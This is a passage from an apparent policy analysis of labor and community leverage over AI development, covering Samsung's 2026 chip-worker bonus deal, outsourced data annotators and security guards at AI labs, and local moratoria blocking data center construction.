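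A shortage can also raise prices, which would offset some of the losses. If Samsung sold 5 percent less memory but got 5 percent more for the rest, its revenue would hardly change. Its competitors would earn more, because they would get the higher price without losing production.

### How the workers built a credible threat

Samsung's workers had tried a strike before, with little success. In July 2024 their union called 6,540 people out on strike, 5,211 of them in chip manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung workers in South Korea begin 3-day strike*. The union had more than 30,000 members, so most stayed at work. The union claimed to have disrupted some chip lines, while Samsung said production was unaffected. The strike had largely petered out by August 1, according to Al Jazeera's *Why are nearly 50,000 Samsung workers about to strike in South Korea?*. In March 2025, union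 members accepted an average raise of 5.1 percent, the same figure Samsung had offered for 2024 before the strikes.

In a September 2025 settlement, SK Hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its annual operating profit into employee bonuses for ten years and removed the limit on individual payments. The settlement changed the mood at Samsung, which still capped bonuses at 50 percent of salary. Membership of what became Samsung's largest union rose from about 6,300 that September to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026).

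The union wanted Samsung to permanently set aside 15 percent of operating profit for bonuses and remove the cap. Samsung offered its memory workers more than their counterparts at SK Hynix would get, but only for 2026. By May 19, nearly 48,000 people, or 38 percent of Samsung's domestic workforce, had signed up to strike, according to the union's count in Reuters' *What are Samsung union workers demanding* (2026). Most of them worked in chips.

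Talks collapsed on May 13, and two days later Samsung's shares fell 8.6 percent. Senior executives then visited the union's office, which Bloomberg described as a rare step. Another round of talks failed on May 20, but the labor minister, Kim Younghoon, mediated in person and the two sides reached a deal that evening, the day before the strike was due to start.

Members approved the deal with 73.7 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 95.5 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash*. For ten years, Samsung will put 10.5 percent of its chip division's operating profit into a new uncapped bonus for the division's staff, paid in shares. The older bonus continues, still capped at 50 percent of salary. Employees also got an average raise of 6.2 percent.

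The ten-year promise depends on the chip division earning at least 200 trillion won (about $133 billion) a year from 2026 to 2028, and at least 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's $20 billion bonus deal fuels wage demands beyond AI sector*.

### What South Korean law allowed

South Korean unions can strike over pay, but they must keep certain work going. On May 18, the Suwon District Court ordered two Samsung unions to maintain normal staffing for safety systems and for work that prevents damage to equipment and wafers. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* reports that each union would have to pay Samsung 100 million won, about $66,000, for each day it violated the order. The court also banned the largest union from occupying key facilities, but it refused to stop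 the unions from urging members to strike.

Samsung then told the unions that 7,087 people would have to report for work each day, according to The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). This is about 15 percent of the number who had signed up to strike. The largest union asked Samsung to assign non-members first, so that fewer members would lose the right to strike. The order ruled out letting unfinished wafers spoil, the most destructive tactic, but tens of thousands of people could still have gone on strike.

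The government also threatened to use emergency arbitration, which lets the labor minister ban a strike for 30 days if it could seriously harm the economy. A state commission first tries to mediate for up to 15 days. If that fails, it can impose a settlement that binds both sides, and the union would find it hard to strike again over the same issue that year. The Financial News' *Estimated losses of up to 100 trillion won* (2026) lists only four earlier uses: one in 1969, one in 1993 and two in 2005. In all four cases, both sides agreed to a settlement before the commission imposed one.

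A 30-day ban would have outlasted the 18-day strike. But the government had reasons to hesitate. It had usually let earlier strikes run for several days before intervening, and Kim Younghoon had once led one of the country's main union federations. The industry minister, however, said an emergency order would be inevitable if the strike went ahead.

A change to South Korean union law took effect in March 2026. It lets subcontracted workers seek to bargain with a company that effectively controls their working conditions, and it limits the damages employers can claim from individual strikers. It also widens the grounds for a lawful dispute to include management decisions that affect working conditions. The wider grounds made little difference to a dispute over bonuses, since unions could already strike over pay.

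Workers at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in the same corporate group, went on strike under such restrictions in 2026. About 2,800 struck for five days in May, and about 400 began a three-week strike in November. A court had ordered the union to keep key manufacturing at normal levels, so the risk of major disruption was fairly low, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (2026). The union had also demanded 15 percent of operating profit for bonuses, and after more than six months it still had no deal. Memory was much scarcer than contract drug manufacturing in 2026, so a strike at Samsung Electronics might have brought a quicker settlement.

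### Why did Samsung settle?

Estimates of the strike's cost differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Newsday (2026) reported the prime minister's warning of up to 100 trillion won in economic damage. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* gives lower figures from a bank and an academic.

| Who made the estimate | Loss in won | What it covers | Reported by |
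|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Kim Min-seok | Up to 100 trillion | Damage to the whole economy | Newsday |
| JPMorgan | Up to 43 trillion | Lost production and higher labor costs | Tom's Hardware |
| An official at South Korea's central bank | About 30 trillion | Lost chip production in a worst case | Reuters |
| The union | 20 to 30 trillion | Total damage from the strike | TrendForce |
| Kwon Seok-joon, Sungkyunkwan University | 10 to 17 trillion | Direct losses | Tom's Hardware |
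| Industry observers | Less than 1 trillion | Quarterly revenue, if memory production slows by 5% | TrendForce |

A loss of between 10 and 30 trillion won seems more plausible than either the highest or the lowest estimate. The highest would require a nearly full shutdown with ruined wafers, which the court's order made less likely. The lowest is based on assumed quarterly sales of about 23 trillion won, but Samsung's operating profit alone was 57.2 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026.

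The new bonus could cost more than that. Analysts expected Samsung as a whole to earn 300 trillion won in 2026. If the chip division alone earned that much, 10.5 percent would be 31.5 trillion won, or about $21 billion. JPMorgan's estimate also includes the cost of meeting the union's demands in full, which the bank put at 7 to 12 percent of annual profit. It put the sales lost during the strike at a little over 4 trillion won. On these figures alone, Samsung would have lost less by letting the workers strike.

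Samsung had already offered about 13 percent of operating profit for 2026, according to Gioino. So the strike threat probably did little to increase the first year's payment. The workers' main gain was that Samsung would keep paying in later years and would include chip units that were losing money.

The bonus also benefits Samsung by giving employees a reason to stay, since they can sell only a third of their shares immediately and have to hold the rest for one or two years. The union's chairman said about 200 people had left for SK Hynix in four months. Samsung also had to consider its customers. Apple and HP had asked how the strike might affect them, and losing a large buyer could have reduced Samsung's sales long after the strike ended.

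### Who gained, and who left the union

Memory workers could receive up to 600 million won each for 2026, or about $400,000, if profits are as high as expected. Employees who make phones and appliances can expect only several million won, or a few thousand dollars. In the smaller union, which mostly represents these employees, 21.1 percent of voters supported the deal.

About 18,000 people had left Samsung's largest union by early June, and it lost its majority status, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). In November, organizers applied to set up a sixth Samsung union, which is expected to focus on the phone and appliance division. These losses may not greatly weaken a future strike in the chip factories, since the people who left were mostly angry that chip workers had gained so much more. But they make it harder for Samsung's workers to bargain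 together.

The deal also set a precedent, as employers had feared. Unions at Hyundai Motor, the internet company Kakao and several shipbuilders demanded a share of operating profit, in some cases up to 30 percent. President Lee Jae Myung, a former labor lawyer, criticized the Samsung union's demand, arguing that investors should share the profits because they take the risks.

### SK Hynix and TSMC

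SK Hynix's workers have won even larger bonuses without a strike. The 2025 agreement made about 33,000 employees eligible for roughly 700 million won each. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that management had promised to pay in cash for ten years, but within a year proposed paying 60 percent in shares. Production workers rejected this and later accepted an even split between cash and shares, with 57.08 percent in favor. Some employees were angry enough to found a new union.

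Samsung's workers, whose agreement also runs for ten years, may have to threaten another strike to keep what they have won.

TSMC's workers could do far more damage to AI development, because few advanced chips are made anywhere else, but unions have very little presence at the company. Under Taiwanese law, only a union can call a strike, and only after mediation fails and a majority of its members vote for it. TSMC also pays regular profit-sharing bonuses, so its employees may feel less need to organize. Unions could still grow there, since Samsung's largest union was also small until a competitor's bonuses gave workers a reason to join.

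### Could chip workers demand a change in AI development?

Samsung's workers wanted a larger share of the profits from AI. None of their main demands concerned how the chips are used, and their new bonus gives them a reason not to raise the subject. If demand for AI memory collapsed and the chip division's profit fell below 200 trillion won, each worker could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars.

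A strike might also affect other customers before AI companies. Samsung gave priority to high-bandwidth memory during the warm-down, so makers of phones and personal computers could have run short first. To slow AI development, strikers would have to stop the lines that make high-bandwidth memory and keep them stopped.

A rough calculation shows how much AI memory the world would lose:

Share of a year's supply lost = company's market share × weeks lost ÷ 52

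In the second quarter of 2025, Samsung had 17 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory and SK Hynix had 62 percent. A complete five-week stoppage at Samsung would therefore remove about 1.6 percent of a year's supply (0.17 × 5 ÷ 52). If both companies stopped, the loss would be about 7.6 percent. Samsung's share has probably grown since then, but even if it had doubled, a stoppage at Samsung alone would remove only about 3 percent. Laboratories would still have the chips already in their data centers.

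The law would be another obstacle. The 2026 change might help workers who wanted a say over robots in their own factory, because robots affect their working conditions. A demand that Samsung stop supplying a military AI project would be much less connected to those conditions, so a strike over it could be unlawful.

Samsung would also resist giving up AI customers much harder than it resisted paying bonuses. Even if it agreed to refuse a single military project, it may have little control over who eventually uses its high-bandwidth memory, because it sells the memory to chip designers such as Nvidia.

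## Do data annotators and other contractors have any leverage?

Unlike Samsung's chip workers, who share an employer and a few large sites, data annotators who work on the same AI model may have different employers, live on different continents and never learn one another's names. An AI lab usually hires a vendor, such as Surge AI, Scale AI or GlobalLogic. The vendor may run its own online platform, as Scale does with Outlier, or bring in staffing agencies. The workers compare two chatbot answers, write a better one or mark errors in code.

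In *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, James Muldoon, who co-wrote a book on this supply chain, tells Jaffe that senior staff at such companies are often in the San Francisco area, while many of the people who do the work are in Kenya, India or the Philippines, often on temporary contracts. He compares one center he visited in East Africa to a "digital sweatshop."

### How each layer weakens a refusal

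Many platforms pay by the task, so a worker who stops loses income at once, while the platform offers the task to somebody else. The platform can also deactivate her account or stop sending her work. Many American annotators are classified as independent contractors, and the National Labor Relations Act does not protect independent contractors who organize.

Secrecy agreements make it risky to discuss the work, and vendors often give projects code names, so workers may not know which lab they work for. They may not know one another either, especially if they work from home. Craig Gent, who studies management by software, told Jaffe that warehouse algorithms keep workers from running into each other, which also makes it harder to organize.

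Vendors can also leave a country. Scale's platform Remotasks abruptly stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024, and its Kenyan workers had no other way to reach the companies that used their labels.

Annotators could stay at work but do less. Gent describes agency workers who were paid 70 percent as much as in-house staff and agreed to work at 70 percent of the normal speed. Annotators could rate answers slowly or carelessly, but vendors often check for this by giving several people the same task or including questions with known answers. A few careless raters would stand out, so a slowdown would need many people who trusted one another.

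Even a whole vendor can withdraw without much effect. Sama, an outsourcing company, had workers in Kenya label violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter for its models. In February 2022, Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect disturbing images. OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

Time magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023) reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000. At that rate, the contracts would cover about 16,000 hours of work, so paying every worker another $2 an hour would have cost about $32,000. This concession would have cost OpenAI very little, but the workers had no way to make refusing it more expensive.

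### General labelers and scarce experts

AI labs increasingly want judgments that only a specialist can make, such as whether a diagnosis is sound or a contract clause is enforceable. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. Doctors, lawyers and experienced programmers have more marketplace bargaining power than general annotators, and most can live on other income if they turn the work down.

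Pay partly reflects this difference. Wired's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) provides the figures for Google's raters, and Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, provides those for experts.

| Work | Pay per hour | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling harmful text for OpenAI in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax | One small project, now several years old |
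| Rating Google's AI answers through GlobalLogic in the US, 2025 | $18 to $32 | Covers the more qualified raters; people hired through subcontractors got the lower rates |
| Expert work through Mercor, 2025 | More than $85 on average | The company's own figure; some projects paid far less |

Nobody knows how many annotators there are. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work of any kind, which is too wide a range to help much here. Company figures can also be misleading. Mercor said in 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or an average of 35 minutes per contractor. Most were presumably idle on any given day, so Mercor had plenty of others to call on if some refused to work.

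The higher pay on a general project can also disappear suddenly. In November 2025, Mercor reportedly ended a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at about $21 an hour, then invited many of them to join a similar one at $16.

Experts also have less leverage once they have handed over their work. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models answer medical questions, OpenAI had 262 physicians help write more than 48,000 scoring criteria. An AI model applies these criteria to new answers. If all 262 physicians refused further work, OpenAI could keep using the criteria until it needed a new or harder test.

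### Replacing human feedback

Laboratories have two main ways to train models with fewer human ratings. The first is to have a model do the rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model write two answers to a request, then had a model choose the one that better followed a written principle, such as avoiding harm. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, though people still rated helpfulness. Lee and colleagues at Google tested a similar method in *RLAIF* (2023). People preferred its summaries to those of a basic model about 70 percent of the time, almost the same rate as for a model trained on human ratings.

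The other way is to train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, to reason by rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, without human examples of reasoning. Its finished model, R1, still used some data that people had selected or corrected.

Human judgment is harder to replace where experts disagree or mistakes are hard to spot. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Its automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. Despite this small gap, OpenAI said the grader was not yet reliable enough to replace the experts. Laboratories also need people to write new tasks and check the automatic graders for errors.

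Annotators may be helping to automate their own jobs. Internal documents seen by Wired suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system that could rate Google's answers automatically. A strike might delay such a system, but it would also give Google another reason to want one.

### What organizing has achieved

Kenya's content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social networks, began organizing before most annotators did. In 2019, Facebook moderators at Sama, led by Daniel Motaung, threatened to strike over pay and conditions. Sama fired Motaung, accusing him of bullying and coercing colleagues, and the strike never happened. After Time reported the story in February 2022, Sama raised the moderators' pay by 30 to 50 percent. The publicity apparently helped the moderators more than the strike threat did, although Time might have had no story without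 the threat.

The gain did not last. Sama stopped doing content moderation in early 2023 and dismissed its Facebook moderators. More than 180 of them sued Sama, Facebook's owner Meta and the contractor that took over the work, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. Meanwhile, some of Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana, where moderators soon had similar complaints.

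Workers have responded by trying to organize across companies and borders. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators and AI workers voted in Nairobi to form a union, and in early 2025 Kenyan annotators founded the Data Labelers Association. In April 2025, unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines, launched a global alliance of content moderators that demands living wages and mental health care wherever the work is done. This is a sensible response to vendors that relocate, because moving to Ghana saves less if Ghanaian workers make the same demands. But the alliance has so far relied on common standards and publicity, and hasn't shown that it could stop work in several countries at once.

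Google's raters in the United States who worked through the vendor Appen got a raise in January 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, which accepts contractors as members. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen, and the raters lost the work. Google did not give the raise as a reason, and Appen was already losing business from other clients, so this may not have been retaliation.

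At GlobalLogic, raters began comparing their pay and recruiting for the same union. Workers told Wired that the company then restricted social chat channels during working hours. In August 2025, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, claiming the company had dismissed them for raising concerns about pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. The raters had not withheld any work, and no concession by either company has become public.

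### The security officers' strike

About 14,000 private security officers in California are also outsourced, but they have a union and work in places where they can meet. The union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, is part of one of the largest American unions. The officers work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, and their clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

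Silicon Valley's security officers took years to organize. The main contractors there recognized their union in January 2017, according to Gizmodo, and the officers ratified their first contract in August 2018. *Silicon Valley security officers ratify first contract* (2018), published by the union's Stand for Security campaign, describes their organizing as part of a movement of service workers that began with janitors in the 1990s.

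Talks on a new contract started in April 2026. The union says the contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents an hour in 2027 and nothing for the following three years, according to Random Lengths News' *A Fight for Dignity* (2026). The Chinese-language World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商* reports that by September the offer was 65 cents over two years. The officers wanted a path to $30 an hour and health insurance for their families. The median California guard, union or not, earned $20.09 an hour, so $30 would be almost a 50 percent raise.

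The dispute affected Anthropic before the union had authorized a strike. In late August, Allied Universal warned that its guards might walk out, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The union said it had not threatened a strike on those days, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Anthropic had reason to be careful because it and OpenAI had received threats against their staff.

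The episode shows that a laboratory takes the loss of its guards seriously but can adapt with little disruption. Anthropic's employees only had to be in the office about a quarter of the time. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, two days at home would have almost no effect on the company. A longer strike could matter more for on-site work, such as maintaining equipment.

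On September 2, the union announced that its members had authorized a strike, and about 80 guards and union representatives rallied in San Francisco (Jones, 2026, *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*). The union accused some contractors of bargaining in bad faith and retaliating against members. If the accusations were true, the contractors could not permanently replace the strikers.

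Security guards walked out on September 18, and KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported that thousands had stopped work across California. World Journal's *爭取時薪30元 舊金山市中心保安大罷工* describes the San Francisco strike as concentrated at a few downtown properties, including Salesforce Tower and 555 California Street. It names banks and Salesforce among the tenants but no AI laboratory. About 3,700 of the union's members work in the city, and many of them stayed on the job. The strike is good evidence that outsourced workers can organize a stoppage, but it is unclear whether it won them a better contract.

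High turnover may also limit the guards' power. Annual turnover among California's guards is 91.6 percent, according to University of California, Berkeley, research cited by World Journal. Contractors are evidently used to replacing guards, and the union has to keep persuading new ones to join.

A much smaller group of guards had more leverage two months later. About 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach threatened to strike in November 2026. They were about 2 percent of their union's workforce at the ports, but thousands of dockworkers were expected to honor their picket line. The watchmen reached a tentative deal on the day their contract expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). The deal's terms were not public, and members still had to approve it.

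AI researchers can work from home, unlike dockworkers, who have to be at the dock to unload a ship. A guards' strike would therefore stop a laboratory's work only if researchers honored the picket line by not working anywhere.

### Going over the vendor's head

Eric Murphy, a guard at Facebook, told Gizmodo in 2018 that technology companies should already have been at the bargaining table. The client sets the budget, so a vendor may be unable to raise wages unless the client pays it more. But American law restricts strikes that target a company other than the workers' own employer, which leaves contractors mainly with lawsuits, publicity and help from the client's employees.

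Workers can win money through lawsuits without stopping work. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims that moderation work had damaged American moderators' mental health, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people who had worked through contractors, so it averaged under $5,000 each before legal fees. Annotators have since sued Scale and Surge in California, alleging that the companies misclassified them as independent contractors. If they won, they could receive back pay and gain the right to organize. But such cases take years, and a vendor may respond by hiring elsewhere.

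Publicity works best when it embarrasses a company the public knows, such as Facebook rather than Sama. A secrecy agreement makes such publicity harder, because workers may have to break it to tell anyone which company they are working for.

The contractors' most useful allies may be the client's own employees, who are much harder to replace than they are. In 2019, more than 900 Google employees signed a letter about the treatment of its contractors. Google then required its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, although many part-time raters did not qualify. In 2024, Google dropped those requirements, which unions could have cited as evidence that it was partly the contractors' employer and had to bargain with them.

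## Can host communities and construction workers stop data centers?

A data center developer cannot quickly replace a site, because it has to find other land with power and water nearby and then ask a different local government for approval. This gives towns and counties leverage, and in 2026 hundreds of them withheld approval. The electricians and pipefitters who build data centers are also hard to replace, but their unions have mostly helped the developers.

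### What a locality can refuse

The table follows a typical American project from the first land deal to construction. The order varies, and some steps overlap. The grid connection is a separate approval that is mainly up to utilities and regulators.

| Step | What the locality can refuse | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Land | To sell or lease public land | It usually has no say over a private sale. |
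| Rezoning | To change what the owner may build there | The land may already allow data centers. |
| Tax relief | To grant rebates or exemptions | The company can build without them. |
| Site plan | A plan that breaks local rules | A plan that meets the rules is hard to refuse. |
| Water and sewers | A connection or extra supply | State law may not let the supplier single out data centers. |
| Building permit | Permission to start work | New rules may not apply once the developer's rights have vested. |

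A locality usually has its best chance to refuse a data center when the project needs rezoning, because the landowner is asking for a change in the rules. In Prosper, Texas, a commission voted 7–0 to recommend denying a zoning change for a $580 million data center. The developer withdrew hours before the town council was due to discuss the proposal, according to CBS News' *Developer behind proposed "Project Tomahawk" data center in North Texas town withdraws*.

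If the zoning already allows a data center, the owner can build one "by right," meaning officials mainly check whether the plan follows existing rules. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) warns that a court may overturn a denial based only on speculation or neighbors' complaints. Courts give councils more freedom to change the rules for everyone, so a council that dislikes one project may be safer passing a general rule than denying that project.

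A host community has to change its rules before a developer's rights vest, because a developer with vested rights can finish a project under the old rules. States disagree about when those rights begin. In some states, a developer who owns the land and holds a permit can claim compensation only if it has also invested in physical construction.

A permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, according to The Legal 500, because a locality may not exclude a lawful land use altogether. Most localities therefore adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving projects. Courts often accept about 12 months as reasonable. Courts have issued few rulings on data centers so far, but developers have sued over local restrictions in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer argues that only the state's utility commission can regulate electricity demand.

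Withholding tax relief is less powerful because it only makes a project more expensive. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves the power to reject large tax districts, with 66 percent in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives.

Even a clear refusal by residents may not stop a data center. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later.

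### The votes and moratoria of 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, 2026). The exception was in North Dakota (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). In Ballotpedia's count for the year through November 4, voters supported tighter controls in 46 of 47 measures (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

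Many of these measures are narrower than a ban. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, caps a data center's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. This allows ordinary data centers but rules out the much larger campuses used for AI. Other measures require voter approval for big projects, pause approvals for as little as 180 days, or only advise officials. A proposed statewide cap in Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

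Councils have acted more often than voters. By early December, about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or area-wide pauses, and five states had suspended approvals of new data centers, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Earlier in the year, an electricians' union official had counted just over 200 counties and municipalities with moratoria, including some that were only proposed. The two counts may use different methods, so comparing them is not a reliable way to measure how fast moratoria have spread.

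Some of these places had no proposed data center to refuse. Boise, Idaho, passed its moratorium with no applications pending. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, also without a specific proposal, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). A moratorium in a place where nobody plans to build blocks no projects by itself, but it removes an alternative for developers whom other towns have turned away, much as Emerson's organized workers gain power by not replacing one another. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border.

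New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a statewide executive order. Until July 2027, the state will deny permits to proposed "hyperscale" (very large) AI data centers unless they pass a comprehensive environmental and economic review, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. Existing data centers can keep running. The legislature had passed a firmer moratorium in June. Texas has also paused new projects, using its control over grid connections, while Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium.

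### Seven hours too late in Aurora?

Aurora, a suburb of Denver, passed a moratorium hours too late to cover one application. It is unclear whether the gap was seven hours or fewer, because the city's letter gives only the date its review began.

The dispute started over a different project, Trident, a 500-megawatt data center that Vantage Data Centers planned to build across the street from homes. It would have been the largest announced in Colorado and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to Out Front Magazine (2026). In August, Mayor Mike Coffman broke a council tie by voting against a six-month moratorium. He later visited the site and changed his mind. In October he supported an indefinite moratorium, which failed 6–5.

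By then a moratorium would not have stopped Trident, because the zoning allowed it by right and Vantage's application was already pending, as a council member explained in Denver7's *Vantage asks Aurora to freeze new data center rules*. Residents kept up the pressure anyway, filing 171 pages of public comments in three weeks. Vantage offered to look for a site farther from homes, but asked the city for at least 90 days without new regulations. Coffman refused. On November 23, Vantage dropped the site.

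Vantage said it was responding to residents' concerns. It probably also needed the city's goodwill, because it was still looking for another site while the council considered ending sales tax incentives and setting new rules on how far data centers must be from homes. If so, Aurora's leverage came more from what Vantage might later ask of the city than from the city's power over Trident.

The same evening, the council unanimously passed a moratorium that lasts until September 30, 2027, or until the city adopts new rules. It covers much of Aurora but leaves undeveloped land in the east open to data centers.

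Microsoft had applied in October to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet on land it owned near the Trident site, and revised the application on November 20. The city's review officially began on November 23, before the council voted, according to CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026). The moratorium therefore seems not to apply to this application, so residents who drove away one large data center may still get a smaller one nearby.

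### How much have communities stopped?

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the best available count of canceled projects. Heatmap's research service continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Two other trackers, Relae and Data Center Watch, give lower or broader figures. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's count, while *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report figures from Data Center Watch.

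| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January to September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | Not stated | At least $260 billion | Heatmap News |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Same | Not stated | About $130 billion | Heatmap News |
| Relae | July to September | Canceled after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
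| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Stan |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |

Of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, seven followed formal denials, four followed zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. None of the trackers gives a reliable total for projects that moved elsewhere.

Heatmap's figure probably undercounts canceled investment, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned cost. But it may exaggerate the country's loss of computing capacity, since some projects might have failed anyway. For example, Energy Storage Solutions gave up a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after local resistance and talk of a two-year moratorium, but TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) lists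 investors' concerns as another reason.

Large technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026. The $260 billion budgeted for canceled projects can't be subtracted from this total, because each project's budget would have covered several years.

Comparing projects by electricity demand is fairer. The 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects American data centers to need by 2035. Projects canceled in the first nine months of 2026 were worth more than twice as much as those canceled in all of 2025. If their power demand grew in proportion, it would equal at least 9 percent of the 2035 figure. That is substantial,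 but opponents have not stopped most of the planned growth.

### Less computing, or the same computing elsewhere?

Vantage is still looking for a site. In Howell Township, Michigan, a company withdrew a rezoning application for about 1,000 acres during a six-month moratorium, and a township official expected the company to return when the moratorium ended. Such cases count as victories for residents, but they may only delay a project or move it elsewhere.

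How much moving matters depends on how many other places would also refuse. Suppose each application takes nine months, a developer tries one place at a time, and every place is equally likely to refuse. Then:

Average time to find a site = 9 months ÷ share of places that approve

If half of all places approve, a developer who applies to one place at a time needs an average of 18 months to find a site. If only a tenth approve, the average is 90 months. The developer can shorten the search by applying in several places at once. Three applications give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one approval when half of places approve, but only about a 27 percent chance when a tenth do. These figures are only illustrative because real decisions influence one another.

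The United States seems closer to the first case. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were eventually canceled, and many other projects met no serious backlash. But in its August poll, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home. If councils followed that opinion almost everywhere, developers would have much more trouble finding other places to build.

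A town's refusal can also benefit companies that already have approved sites elsewhere, such as in the next county. The National Law Review article, which advises developers and investors, says early market commentary suggests that operating data centers and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable. With less new competition, their owners may be able to charge higher rents. This makes economic sense, but the commentary is not evidence from actual sales.

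Frontier laboratories could probably pay higher data center rents more easily than smaller AI companies. They also have time to adjust, because a site that a town rejects today might not have opened for a year or more. Widespread local refusals are therefore more likely to slow the growth of compute and raise its price than to interrupt the training of current models.

Some refusals hardly affect AI. The developer in Prosper described its project as a center for internet connectivity, and its application did not mention AI.

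### Why construction unions support data centers

Electricians install a data center's power systems, and pipefitters install much of its cooling. Both are in short supply, and unions are rushing to recruit apprentices, according to AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026). In the Washington, D.C., area, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) says its members build 97 percent of data centers. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) describes an apprentice there who had just moved to a 60-hour week because the contractor wanted to finish quickly. If a crew working 60-hour weeks cut back to 40, it would do a third less work. But an organized refusal of overtime could be an unprotected partial strike under American law.

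Developers elsewhere can turn to non-union labor. Associated Builders and Contractors, whose members are mostly non-union firms, says 42 percent of members with more than $100 million in annual revenue have data-center contracts.

The IBEW has used its influence to help data centers get built. It called on its 900,000 members to ask elected officials to oppose any moratorium (Hsu, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). Electricians' and plumbers' unions have also partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoria (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

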